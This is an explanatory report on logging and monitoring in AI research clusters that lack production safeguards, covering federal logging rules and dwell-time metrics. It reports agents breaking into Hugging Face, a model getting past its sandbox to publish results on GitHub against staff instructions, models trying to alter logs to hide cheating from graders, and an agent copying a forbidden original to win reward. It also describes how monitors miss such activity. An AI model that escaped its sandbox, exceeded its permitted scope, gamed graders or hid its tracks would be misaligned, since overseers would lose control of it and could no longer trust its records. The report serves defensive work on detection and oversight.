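# Monitoring and logging in internal AI research environments that lack production safeguards

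## What an internal AI research environment is and which safeguards it lacks

An internal AI research environment is the group of computing clusters on which a developer trains its models and tests them before release. It is separate from the production systems that answer customers' requests, and it often holds models that no customer will ever use. Much of the work there now involves agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a browser or a command shell (a text interface for operating a computer), and left to take many steps towards a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the United States agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools.

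Security staff who watch these clusters have the unusual task of monitoring test software that can act on its own, often after the developer has removed some of the protections it uses for released models.

### One run, from container to transcript

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later described its own cluster in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). One of the tests on that cluster was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a software vulnerability and write a working exploit for it.

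A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, starts a container, which is a group of processes with its own files, separated from the rest of the host machine. OpenAI gave each run its own container. The container serves as a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's code away from other systems. The model itself usually runs elsewhere. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a sandbox whose only outside connection by default is to the model's API.

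The agent software, called the harness, passes the task to the model. The model writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then requests a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command in the container and returns the output. The model reads that output and writes its next step, and the loop can go on for minutes or days.

Agents often need software libraries during a task. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package registries directly, so it ran an internal package mirror, a server that fetches and keeps copies of packages. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Internet access rules varied by dataset, with some tasks meant to run offline and others with a limited browser. OpenAI set this network boundary separately from the container, partly to keep agents away from prohibited destinations and partly to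 let staff see which model had done what on the network.

At the end, a grader, which may be a short program or another model, scores the result. Grading can be very simple. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in a capture-the-flag test, the agent has to break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret information (the "flag"). The grader then only needs to compare the agent's answer with the flag.

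The system stores the transcript, which contains the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, and the container can then be deleted. NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, because it makes it harder for agents to coordinate without permission. However, investigators lose anything that nobody copied out of the container before its deletion. Running the task again is a poor substitute, because a model may behave differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (2026) includes this difficulty among the findings of a workshop that NIST held in May 2026.

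Reinforcement learning uses the same sequence to train a model. The score becomes a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Then a new batch of runs starts. Engineers call each run a rollout, and there are far too many for any staff to read. After the July intrusion, OpenAI used automated techniques to review millions of rollouts. In the same month, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, counting only those in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access.

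By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks, each with its own tools and grader, faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged over 10% of the tasks in its production mix for faults ranging from misconfiguration to scoring that a model could cheat. Broken tasks are also a security problem, because an agent that cannot complete a task will often look for a workaround, and the grader sometimes rewards it. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without access to the original program. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward, so a cluster that kept only the scores would have recorded a success.

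### What researchers switch off, and why

Around a released model the developer places several protections:

- Misuse classifiers are separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited requests. Anthropic's classifiers block malware development and the writing of offensive exploits, among other things.
- System prompts are standing instructions that the developer places ahead of anything the user writes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they encourage the model to stay within bounds.
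- Action review puts a second model between the agent and its tools. The "auto-review" mode of Codex checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and then blocks a risky call or asks the user.
- Usage monitoring looks for signs of abuse in the traffic, during a session or afterwards.

OpenAI writes that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards (such as safety classifiers and model training)" used in its external deployments. The models in the July incident ran without the cyber classifiers, the production system prompts, or auto-review. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled".

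Internal research environments lack these safeguards mainly because developers need to measure what a model can do. A developer that wants to know whether a model can write a dangerous exploit learns little if a classifier stops every attempt, because the score then reflects the classifier. Anthropic gives the same reason but says that testing without safeguards is safe only if the developer contains the evaluation properly. A second reason is that, during training, a model may learn to evade a monitor rather than avoid the behaviour if the monitor's verdict affects the reward. When Anthropic added a classifier to its reinforcement-learning runs in August 2026, it had to modify the design to avoid rewarding evasion.

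Neither argument accounts for all the missing safeguards. To measure a model's full capability, developers must remove anything that blocks it, but they can still monitor it. A monitor that only records, or that stops a run when the agent leaves the agreed scope, does not affect the score on the intended task. Yet the runs that Anthropic examined lacked both the usual monitoring and the classifiers. At OpenAI, the gap seems to have been partly due to habit, since its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding agents rather than research workloads. Software can also control blocking and recording with the same switch, so that turning off blocking also stops the recording.

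It is hard to say exactly how much difference the missing safeguards make. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, running the model with Codex's production harness and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than one per cent of its former level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout OpenAI tested. These effects are large, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, on an incident whose course it already knew, and the first figure does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness.

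Engineers can easily remove classifiers because they run outside the model, but this leaves the model's safety training in place, since that training changes the weights. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents had no classifiers but still had their safety training. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions for some tests, which lack that training and so should refuse much less. OpenAI's sentence about research workloads includes "model training" among the safeguards that are often absent, so its admission extends beyond classifiers. Research clusters also run checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and prototypes that nobody plans to release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", as Gioino reports. He added that the evaluations developers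 publish before a release may not represent the settings in which the model has run.

### An intruder, an insider and the model

Monitoring in such a cluster has to catch three actors. An outside intruder has to gain access, which tends to leave traces such as a log-in from an unfamiliar address, the use of a stolen password, or a new program on a host. An insider already has valid credentials and stands out only when they do something their job doesn't require. The insider may not be malicious. For example, Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weakened protections.

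The remaining actor is the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a mild example that involved no thief or stolen password. An unreleased model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way past the sandbox restrictions and then publishing its result.

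NIST, NSA and CISA call this kind of event a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The agencies contrast a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. If an outsider has steered the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page it reads, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and the case is not primarily a control incident. This distinction is harder to draw in practice because the commands may look identical on the host and on the network in both cases. An investigator may need the text the model received to tell where the commands came from.

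A model is an unusual subject for security monitoring, partly because it is authorized to be in the environment and its job includes running unfamiliar code. In a cybersecurity test, its job also includes scanning networks and exploiting flaws, so a detection rule written for human intruders would constantly trigger false alarms. Anthropic observes that such tests select for persistence and for creativity in probing the surroundings, and that developers run them many thousands of times. A useful monitor checks whether the agent has left the scope of its task, which requires knowing what the task was.

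The model also writes part of the evidence. Its chain of thought is often the most direct clue to why it did something, but the model can be wrong. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude spent most of each run treating real systems on the internet as parts of a simulation, because it had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access. Someone reading only its reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

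OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. It reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that there was little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Chan's colleague Sam Manning put it more strongly, telling Gioino and other reporters that the agents were trying to "cover their tracks". OpenAI's account is more specific, but the company is assessing its own logs. Training can also damage this evidence. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because it fears teaching a model to hide its reasoning.

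### Where activity leaves a record

Since the model's own text is not enough, engineers collect telemetry, the data that systems emit about their own activity, at several layers.

| Layer | What engineers can record there |
|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, chain of thought, answers, and sometimes readings of the model's internal activity |
| Agent software | Tool calls and their results, the task and its scope, the start and end of the run, the score |
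| Host | Processes, file changes and gains in privilege on the machine that runs the container |
| Network | Connections, destinations, volumes of data, blocked attempts |
| Identity | Log-ins, issued credentials, and the actions of each account |
| Control plane | New containers, machines and accounts, and changes to their configuration or rights |

The control plane is the set of services that create and configure everything else, so a change there can matter more than any single command inside a container.

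Monitoring at any one layer can miss things. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop found that monitoring of networks, individual machines and identities may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised agent action, and participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry" to fill the gap. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies' guide lists the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor but omits identity, although identity records are evidence that agents do not write. Parnes co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point about authorship is sound, provided the identities are distinct. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package mirror, and a log of that credential's use would not by itself show which agent had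 acted.

A log is a stored record of events. A monitor is a program or person that examines activity for signs of trouble, and an alert is the message a monitor sends after finding them. Suppose a container tries to reach a forbidden address. The firewall blocks the attempt and logs it. A monitor counts these log entries and alerts the on-call engineer when there are ten within a minute. Any of these steps can fail. The firewall may keep no log, nobody may have set up a monitor to read it, or the engineer may dismiss the alert as harmless.

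Monitors also differ in when they act. Anthropic now has a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and notifies a human. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A later review can discover a break-in but can't stop it, and reviewing only a sample may miss the transcript that shows it.

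A monitor that checks actions one at a time can pass every step of a plan whose result nobody would have approved, so OpenAI built one that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several monitors that the company had arranged in sequence by October 2026, from light classifiers that read the model's internal activity up to human responders. One is a model that reviews an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language article on the same system, describes a further stage for sensitive workloads that checks the transcript against network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. That comparison works only if both records survive and an investigator can match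 them to the same run.

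## Security logging rules before AI agents, 2006 to 2024

Security agencies settled most of what an organisation should record about its computers long before developers ran AI agents. Their rules assume that a known person, or a program working for one, acts on a system at a particular time, and that an investigator may later need to reconstruct the event. Most of this also applies to an AI research cluster, but the person behind an action is often unknown there because many jobs may use the same account.

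The oldest guide still current is NIST's SP 800-92, *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), which covers log entries from creation to disposal. NIST describes it as a high-level guide without step-by-step instructions. *Log Management* (Radack, 2006), a NIST bulletin, lists the hardware, software, networks and media that generate, transmit, store, analyse and dispose of log data.

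NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that includes a family on audit and accountability. One control in that family, AU-2, appears in *ADR 0001 logging management nist controls*, a design document from the drone company DroneUp. AU-2 requires an organisation to identify which events its system can log, choose which of them to log, and explain why that choice is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that logged only log-ins and network connections on a cluster running many AI agents would struggle to explain why those records were adequate.

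### What an event record contains

The most detailed rules came from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) after intruders compromised SolarWinds, a supplier of network software to many federal agencies. In memorandum M-21-31, Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, required civilian agencies to put the following into each event record, where applicable:

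- an accurate timestamp
- a status code for the type of event
- a device identifier, such as the hardware address of a network card
- a session or transaction ID
- the source and destination IP addresses, and the number that identifies the network operator
- the response time, and additional headers such as those of a web request
- where appropriate, the user name and the command executed
- where possible, a unique identifier for the event

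In August 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from eight other countries, adopted a nearly identical list as a good baseline for any organisation. Both documents include the user name and the command only "where appropriate", although someone investigating an agent's behaviour would probably look at those two fields first.

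Young also ranked dozens of log types by how useful they were for detecting threats, from criticality 0 (the most useful) to 3, and tied four maturity tiers to the ranking.

| Tier | Rating | Logs the agency must keep | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | Criticality 0 missing or incomplete | None |
| EL1 | Basic | Criticality 0 | August 2022 |
| EL2 | Intermediate | Criticality 0 to 2 | February 2023 |
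| EL3 | Advanced | All levels | August 2023 |

Criticality 0 includes log-ins, the use of credentials, and the commands, processes and package installations on a Linux machine. A record of where each container runs has criticality 1, the processes and unexpected connections inside it have criticality 2, and events across a cluster of containers have criticality 3. An agency could therefore earn the basic rating without keeping any records specific to containers, which is where agents on a research cluster do most of their work.

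### Clocks, collection and protection

Investigators usually match records from different machines by time. Young required timestamps to the millisecond in one standard format, with GPS as the reference clock. Agencies without GPS had to use NIST's authenticated time service or, as a last resort, public time servers. The Australian Signals Directorate prefers Coordinated Universal Time, which has no time zones or daylight saving, and recommends several time sources in case one fails.

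Agencies then had to forward their logs automatically, encrypted and in near real time, to central storage and to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which searches logs from many machines and raises alerts. Logs kept only on a device can be lost, because many devices overwrite their oldest entries when storage fills up and some intruders delete local logs. Late delivery also delays detection. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests filtering logs before they reach the SIEM, since sending everything can be expensive.

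A central copy of the logs is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. M-21-31 restricted access to staff with a job-related need and required agencies to record who had viewed the logs. Agencies also had to back logs up promptly, for example to write-once media, and check closed files against stored hashes, short codes that change if the contents change. If logging stopped unexpectedly, those responsible for monitoring had to receive an alert in near real time. The cloud requirements also covered changes to the alert rules, under the heading "Audit the Auditor". The Australian guidance adds that logs should be stored on a separate or segmented network, so that an intruder who controls the main systems can't easily reach them. The same separation would help against an agent that tries to edit the record of its own run.

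### How long to keep the records

Young required nearly every type of log to be kept for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search it easily, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. If the second period follows the first, the total is 30 months. Full packet capture, a copy of the network traffic itself, had to be kept for only 72 hours.

The Australian Signals Directorate sets no fixed period for keeping logs and asks organisations to choose one based on risk. It warns that default retention periods are often too short, because an incident can take up to 18 months to discover and some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before doing obvious harm. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days could delete the record of how such malware got in before detecting it.

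### Why research clusters fit badly

Developers train large AI models on high-performance computing systems, which use fast networks to connect many machines working on one problem. *High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into four zones: compute nodes, data storage, an access zone where users log in and transfer data, and a management zone. The management zone runs the scheduler and the time service and stores the whole system's logs, so these clusters are well suited to central log collection and synchronised clocks. Most of the difficulties come from limits on what the compute and storage zones can record.

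Speed causes several of these logging gaps. Nodes often read and write one another's memory directly, and Guo and colleagues warn that this traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its protections. M-21-31 ranks warnings from SELinux, one of those protections, among the most critical Linux logs, but SELinux cannot log a transfer that the kernel never handled. Because firewalls can slow large transfers, many centres place their data transfer machines in a "Science DMZ", a network segment built for moving scientific data without a conventional firewall in the path. These centres have no firewall logs for that traffic and must rely on records from routers or the transfer machines.

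Full packet capture is hardly possible at speeds like 100 gigabits per second. A fully loaded link at that speed carries about 3.2 petabytes in 72 hours. An entire high-performance system often has a few petabytes of storage or more, so the traffic on one link could fill a substantial part of it. Connection records are a more realistic choice because they are much smaller, holding addresses and traffic volumes but not contents.

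Researchers also object to software that slows their jobs. Guo and colleagues write that users may value security only as long as it doesn't significantly slow the system and impede research, and that most centres spend their resources on performance rather than on security tools. The objection is reasonable for sensors on the compute nodes. In a training run spread over thousands of machines, each step often has to wait for the slowest one, so a sensor that delays one machine can delay them all. Records from the scheduler, the package mirror or the identity service take almost no processor time from the job, so a developer can't justify leaving them out on performance grounds.

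Investigators will also find less evidence on disk than they would in an office network. Some compute nodes have no disks, and administrators of the fast shared file systems may delete files once they reach a certain age. These file systems may also be too large to copy for forensic examination. Investigators have even less time to collect evidence from short-lived containers, because a retention rule protects only the logs already stored outside the container.

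Unusual behaviour may be hard to spot even in complete logs. The Australian guidance concentrates on intruders who "live off the land", using tools already present on a system so their activity looks ordinary. Its case study is Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021 using valid credentials and standard administration tools. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing activity with a baseline of normal behaviour, and on Linux it suggests logging the use of programs such as python and the file downloader curl. On a research cluster where thousands of jobs run python every night, these log entries can help an investigator later, but they are too common to be useful as alerts.

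### One package, one account, many jobs

A hypothetical case shows what goes wrong when jobs share an account. A job starts in a container on node 212 and downloads version 4.2 of a software library from the cluster's package mirror. Weeks later, staff learn that version 4.2 contained malicious code.

Suppose first that every researcher has a separate account. The mirror's log has a line with the time (14:03:07.218), the account "mlin", the address of node 212, the file requested, and a success code. The scheduler's log shows that mlin submitted job 5521, which ran on node 212 from 14:01 to 14:09. The investigator can match the two lines in a few minutes and ask the researcher about the job.

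Now suppose that every job uses the account "research", much as many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for its package mirror. The line in the mirror's log is the same except that the name is now "research", so the investigator has to work from the address instead. Node 212 was running 40 containers at the time. Each had a private address, but the node replaced these with its own address on outgoing traffic, so all 40 appear in the mirror's log under the same address.

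The investigator could still identify the job if the node logged each translation, which pairs a container's private address with a port number on the node. They would look up the port, find the private address, and check which container held that address at 14:03. This works only if the mirror also recorded the port. Young's minimum fields include addresses but not ports. The memorandum requires ports only for particular types of log, such as firewall and web proxy logs. The clocks also have to agree. If a new container took over the private address ten seconds after the old one stopped, a clock error of more than ten seconds could lead the investigator to the wrong job.

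The container's records are unlikely to help, because its list of installed packages disappeared when the container did, at 14:09. The host's list has no entry for version 4.2 because the job installed that version inside the container.

| Question | Separate accounts | One shared account |
|---|---|---|
| When did a job fetch version 4.2? | Mirror log | Mirror log |
| Who submitted the job? | Mirror log | Only by tracing address, port and container |
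| Which job was it? | Scheduler log, if that person had one job on the node | Only by the same tracing |
| What else did that job fetch? | Mirror log, with the same condition | Only by tracing every download |
| Whose access should staff suspend? | One researcher's | Everyone's |

The last question matters most during an incident. Suspending the shared account would stop every job that needs a package, so staff may hesitate to do it over one suspicious log entry. The shared account also weakens alerts. The Australian guidance lists sign-ins from several places at once as a warning sign, but an account that serves thousands of jobs produces them constantly. Staff would have to turn off that alert for the shared account, even though it is the account that most needs monitoring.

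Separate accounts for researchers only partly solve the problem on an AI cluster, where one person may start thousands of agent runs in an afternoon. The mirror's log would list all of them under one username, "mlin". A credential issued to each job, which expires when the job ends, would identify the run and let staff cut it off without disturbing the rest. However, the service issuing these credentials would have to keep up with the scheduler as it starts containers, and research would stop if the service failed. This helps to explain why teams fall back on a shared password or token. Even with a credential for each job, the log wouldn't show whether a person or a model chose the package. Recording that requires the AI-specific fields described in a later section.

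### Where the documents stand in 2026

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), also known as M-26-14, rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. Vought wrote that some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use, had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memorandum requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It gave the US cybersecurity agency CISA 90 days, until 20 August, to publish a reference design for agencies. One analyst, speaking to the news site CyberScoop, asked what harm might come from withdrawing the old rules before the new directives were in place, while another observer praised the change.

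If an incident took 18 months to discover, the upper figure in the Australian guidance, logs from when it began would be gone under the shorter one-year period but still available under the older 30-month rule. The new memorandum is also inconsistent about its minimum. Its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but its maturity scale requires six months only at the highest level, "Optimal", and three months at "Advanced", which agencies must reach within 320 days of the reference design's publication.

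Vought makes identity a firmer requirement than Young did. Agencies must collect logs that let them determine "the identity used for performing operations", and Vought drops the qualifier "where appropriate". A shared account named "research" could still satisfy this wording, because it is the identity that the job used. M-26-14 also measures coverage against an inventory of equipment and software, which agencies update daily at the higher levels. A daily inventory would miss a container that ran for eight minutes. Neither memorandum applies to a private developer's own research cluster, and the Australian guidance is advisory, so an AI developer can adopt or ignore any of them.

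NIST's own guides have changed more slowly. In October 2023 the agency released a draft replacement for SP 800-92, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), for comment. According to NIST's *Log Management* page, it is still working through the responses. The draft covers only planning, not how to implement logging technology or use the logs, which are the hardest parts for teams running a research cluster.

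The newer *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), was published in final form in May 2026. It starts from a standard set of SP 800-53 controls for moderate-risk systems and adapts 60 of them to HPC clusters, taking into account how they affect performance. Its abstract lists AI training among the uses of these clusters and protecting AI models among the reasons to secure them. It is therefore the closest of the established rules to an AI developer's situation, although it treats the cluster as a computing facility and does not focus specifically on agents.

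NIST now plans to bring AI into its logging guidance. NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises a 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, includes work on how logging should change so that staff can detect and investigate AI incidents. According to the news site MeriTalk, this could lead NIST to update SP 800-92, or to add resources alongside it, to cover events in a model's life cycle, telemetry, provenance (where a model and its data came from) and forensic evidence. The report also includes plans to revise NIST's incident-response guide and to develop separate voluntary principles for agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation, the subject of the October 2026 practices.

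Participants noted that investigators want to keep prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but these may contain sensitive information. The problem was milder under the older rules, because a conventional log entry might reveal a user name and a web address, whereas a transcript can contain entire documents, source code or a password that the agent found. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to give users access only to the logs they need for their job would matter more for transcripts. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for any of this work.

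## How security teams measure the time to detect an intrusion

Investigators use timestamps to work out when an intrusion began and when somebody noticed it. Security teams use the time between the two to measure their own performance, and security companies publish medians and averages from their clients' cases. The figures are hard to compare because one team may count an intrusion as detected when software raises an alert, while another waits until a person understands what has happened.

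### Six moments on one time line

The table follows an invented intrusion on a research cluster.

| Moment | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First compromise | An intruder gains access, or an agent first leaves the limits of its task | Monday 09:00 |
| First recorded evidence | A log stores a trace of the activity | Monday 09:02 |
| First alert | A monitor sends a message about it | Monday 11:30 |
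| Acknowledgement | A person opens the alert and takes charge of it | Monday 12:10 |
| Correct diagnosis | Someone realises that it is an intrusion | Tuesday 10:10 |
| Containment | The activity can do no further harm | Tuesday 11:00 |

The engineer who opened the alert took the activity for a network scan that belonged to a cybersecurity test. A colleague noticed the mistake the next morning. Subtracting the times gives five intervals:

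- Time to detect = first alert − first compromise (2 hours 30 minutes)
- Time to acknowledge = acknowledgement − first alert (40 minutes)
- Time to diagnose = correct diagnosis − acknowledgement (22 hours)
- Dwell time = correct diagnosis − first compromise (25 hours 10 minutes)
- Time to contain = containment − correct diagnosis (50 minutes)

Dwell time is the sum of the times to detect, acknowledge and diagnose. For n intrusions with detection times d₁ to dₙ, the mean time to detect (MTTD) is (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n. The mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) averages the times to acknowledge in the same way.

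Teams define these terms differently. Some measure MTTD up to the diagnosis, which makes it the same as mean dwell time, and some measure time to contain from the first alert. Depending on the definition, a team could truthfully report that it detected the invented intrusion in 2.5 hours or in 25. The definition also affects what the team tries to fix. Most of the delay in this example came after the alert, so a faster monitor would have saved little time.

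Investigators rarely know exactly when a compromise began, so they measure dwell time from the earliest trace they can find. TechTarget's *News brief* likewise defines it as the time from the initial signs of compromise to detection. Poor records can therefore make dwell time look shorter than it was. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, that lasted 393 days on average before detection. If the victim of a 393-day intrusion kept logs for only 90 days and no older evidence survived elsewhere, investigators could put the dwell time at less than a quarter of its true length.

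When the intruder is an agent that already has permission to be on the cluster, no break-in marks the start of the compromise. An investigator has to decide when it began by comparing the agent's transcript with its task and finding the first step outside the task's scope. If the agent then breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the victim and the developer each have a separate dwell time.

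### Mandiant's median since 2011

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for its clients, publishes the best-known series of dwell times in its annual *M-Trends* report. The report uses the median, the middle value when cases are ordered by length. *M-Trends 2025* is the 16th edition (Kutscher, 2025). An early edition, covering intrusions in 2011, gave a median of 416 days.

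The medians from later editions appear in Bruneau's *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (2016), Bisson (2018), HITB's *Mandiant*, ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

| Year of the cases | Median dwell time in days | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | Mandiant |
| 2015 | 146 | Bruneau |
| 2016 | 99 | Bisson |
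| 2017 | 101 | Bisson |
| 2020 | 24 | HITB |
| 2021 | 21 | HITB |
| 2022 | 16 | ITWeb |
| 2023 | 10 | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | 11 | SecurityWeek |
| 2025 | 14 | Mandiant |

The years are not perfectly comparable. For example, the 2021 figure covers a period that began in October 2020, according to IT Brew's *A low ‘dwell time’ reflects a high-speed security landscape* (2022).

Victims who find an intrusion themselves usually find it much sooner than those who hear about it from someone else, such as the police or another company. In 2011, 94% of Mandiant's clients learned of the intrusion from outsiders. For 2015, IKANOW's *should we celebrate breach dwell time now 21 weeks*, a vendor's blog post, reports that organisations found 47% of intrusions themselves, after 56 days, and that the other 53% had a dwell time of 320 days. The 2025 medians in the next table come from Help Net Security's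 *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Year | Found internally | Told by an outsider | Told by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6% | 94% | Not separate |
| 2015 | 47%, 56 days | 53%, 320 days | Not separate |
| 2024 | 43%, 10 days | 43%, 26 days | 14%, 5 days |
| 2025 | 52%, about 9 days | 34%, about 25 days | 14% |

Help Net Security reports that the median time to detect an intrusion when an outside party notified the victim rose from 11 days in 2024. Mandiant's own summary for that year gives 26 days, so the median may not have risen.

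In the 2025 figures, the overall median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14, even though organisations found more of the intrusions themselves and the medians for internal discovery and outside notification both fell slightly. This can happen because the medians of separate groups don't determine the median of the whole. Mandiant saw slightly fewer cases that ended within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months. It attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, both of which had a median dwell time of 122 days. The rise may therefore reflect a change in the mix of intruders rather than slower detection. The North Korean cases also show how long an insider with valid credentials can go unnoticed.

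### How fast intruders move

Many intruders move to a second system in far less time than these medians. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's initial access and their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives the earlier averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024.

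ReliaQuest, a competitor, found an average breakout time of 34 minutes among its customers in 2025, with a fastest time of four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). The two companies' averages are close, which suggests that half an hour is a reasonable estimate for the criminal cases they see. But the averages cover only intruders who got past the first machine, because an intrusion stopped there has no breakout time.

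An intruder may not need to move to a second machine to steal data. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike case in which data began to leave the network within four minutes of the first access. On a research cluster, the first container an intruder reaches might already have access to valuable files.

Some criminal groups specialise in gaining access, which they then pass to another group. Mandiant reports that the median time from initial access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. This figure is easy to misread because the second group may still wait before doing anything. Help Net Security describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's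 first interactive activity. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

Defenders have published less about how quickly they contain intrusions. A ReliaQuest executive told Infosecurity Magazine that containment took 16 hours on average without automation and four minutes with the company's AI agents. ReliaQuest sells those agents, and the comparison would be unfair if the automated cases were simpler, such as a single stolen password that software could disable. Still, a team that needs close to 16 hours will usually be too late to stop an intruder who moves on after half an hour.

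### Bias in the published figures

All of these publishers sell security services, and their reports help advertise those services. The numbers may still be accurate, but they cover only the cases each company sees. Mandiant's figures for 2025 come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations, so they exclude organisations that dealt with an intrusion without calling Mandiant.

Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares the latest median detection times published by Mandiant (eleven days), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 (seven days) and Sophos (two days). Sophos's own figures help explain the difference. Its median was seven days for clients who called it in to respond to an incident, but for clients whose systems it monitored continuously, the median was three days for ransomware and one day for other intrusions. A company that counts both kinds of client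 could lower its overall median by signing up more monitoring customers, without detecting anything faster.

Surveys do not depend on one company's case files, but they rely on what respondents know and remember. ITPro's *‘Every hour ransomware goes undetected drastically increases its potential blast radius’* covers a survey by the security firm ExtraHop, in which intruders went unnoticed for an average of two and a half weeks. Nearly half of the organisations said they had detected the intrusion only after the intruders had stolen data, which dwell-time figures do not show.

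All of these data sets leave out intrusions that nobody has found, because dwell time can't be measured until an intrusion is detected. Statisticians can adjust for cases still in progress if they know how many there are, but a security team doesn't know how many intrusions it has missed.

Better detection can therefore make the published figure worse. Suppose a team finds three intrusions, after 5, 8 and 12 days, so the median is 8. It then searches its old logs and finds two more that lasted 300 days each. The median rises to 12 and the mean from about 8 days to 125. Something similar may have happened in 2017, when Mandiant's median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, said in 2018 that more intrusions had come to light that had been active for several hundred days. He called this a positive development that "increases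 the dwell time statistic", as Bisson reports.

Extortion, by contrast, lowers the median detection time. A ransomware group encrypts or steals files, then reveals the intrusion to the victim by demanding money. Attackers told the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025. The median for attacker notification in 2024 was five days, but the defenders in those cases had detected nothing, and the harm had usually happened already. If extortion became more common, the overall median could fall without any improvement in monitoring. IT Brew links the decline up to 2021 to both attackers and defenders working faster.

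A team can also lower its average by counting trivial events. Suppose it had four serious intrusions last year and took 100 hours on average to detect them. If it adds 96 harmless port scans that its firewall reported within a minute, the mean time to detect falls to about four hours and the median to less than a minute. These figures are useful only if the team says which events it counted.

### Two teams with five intrusions each

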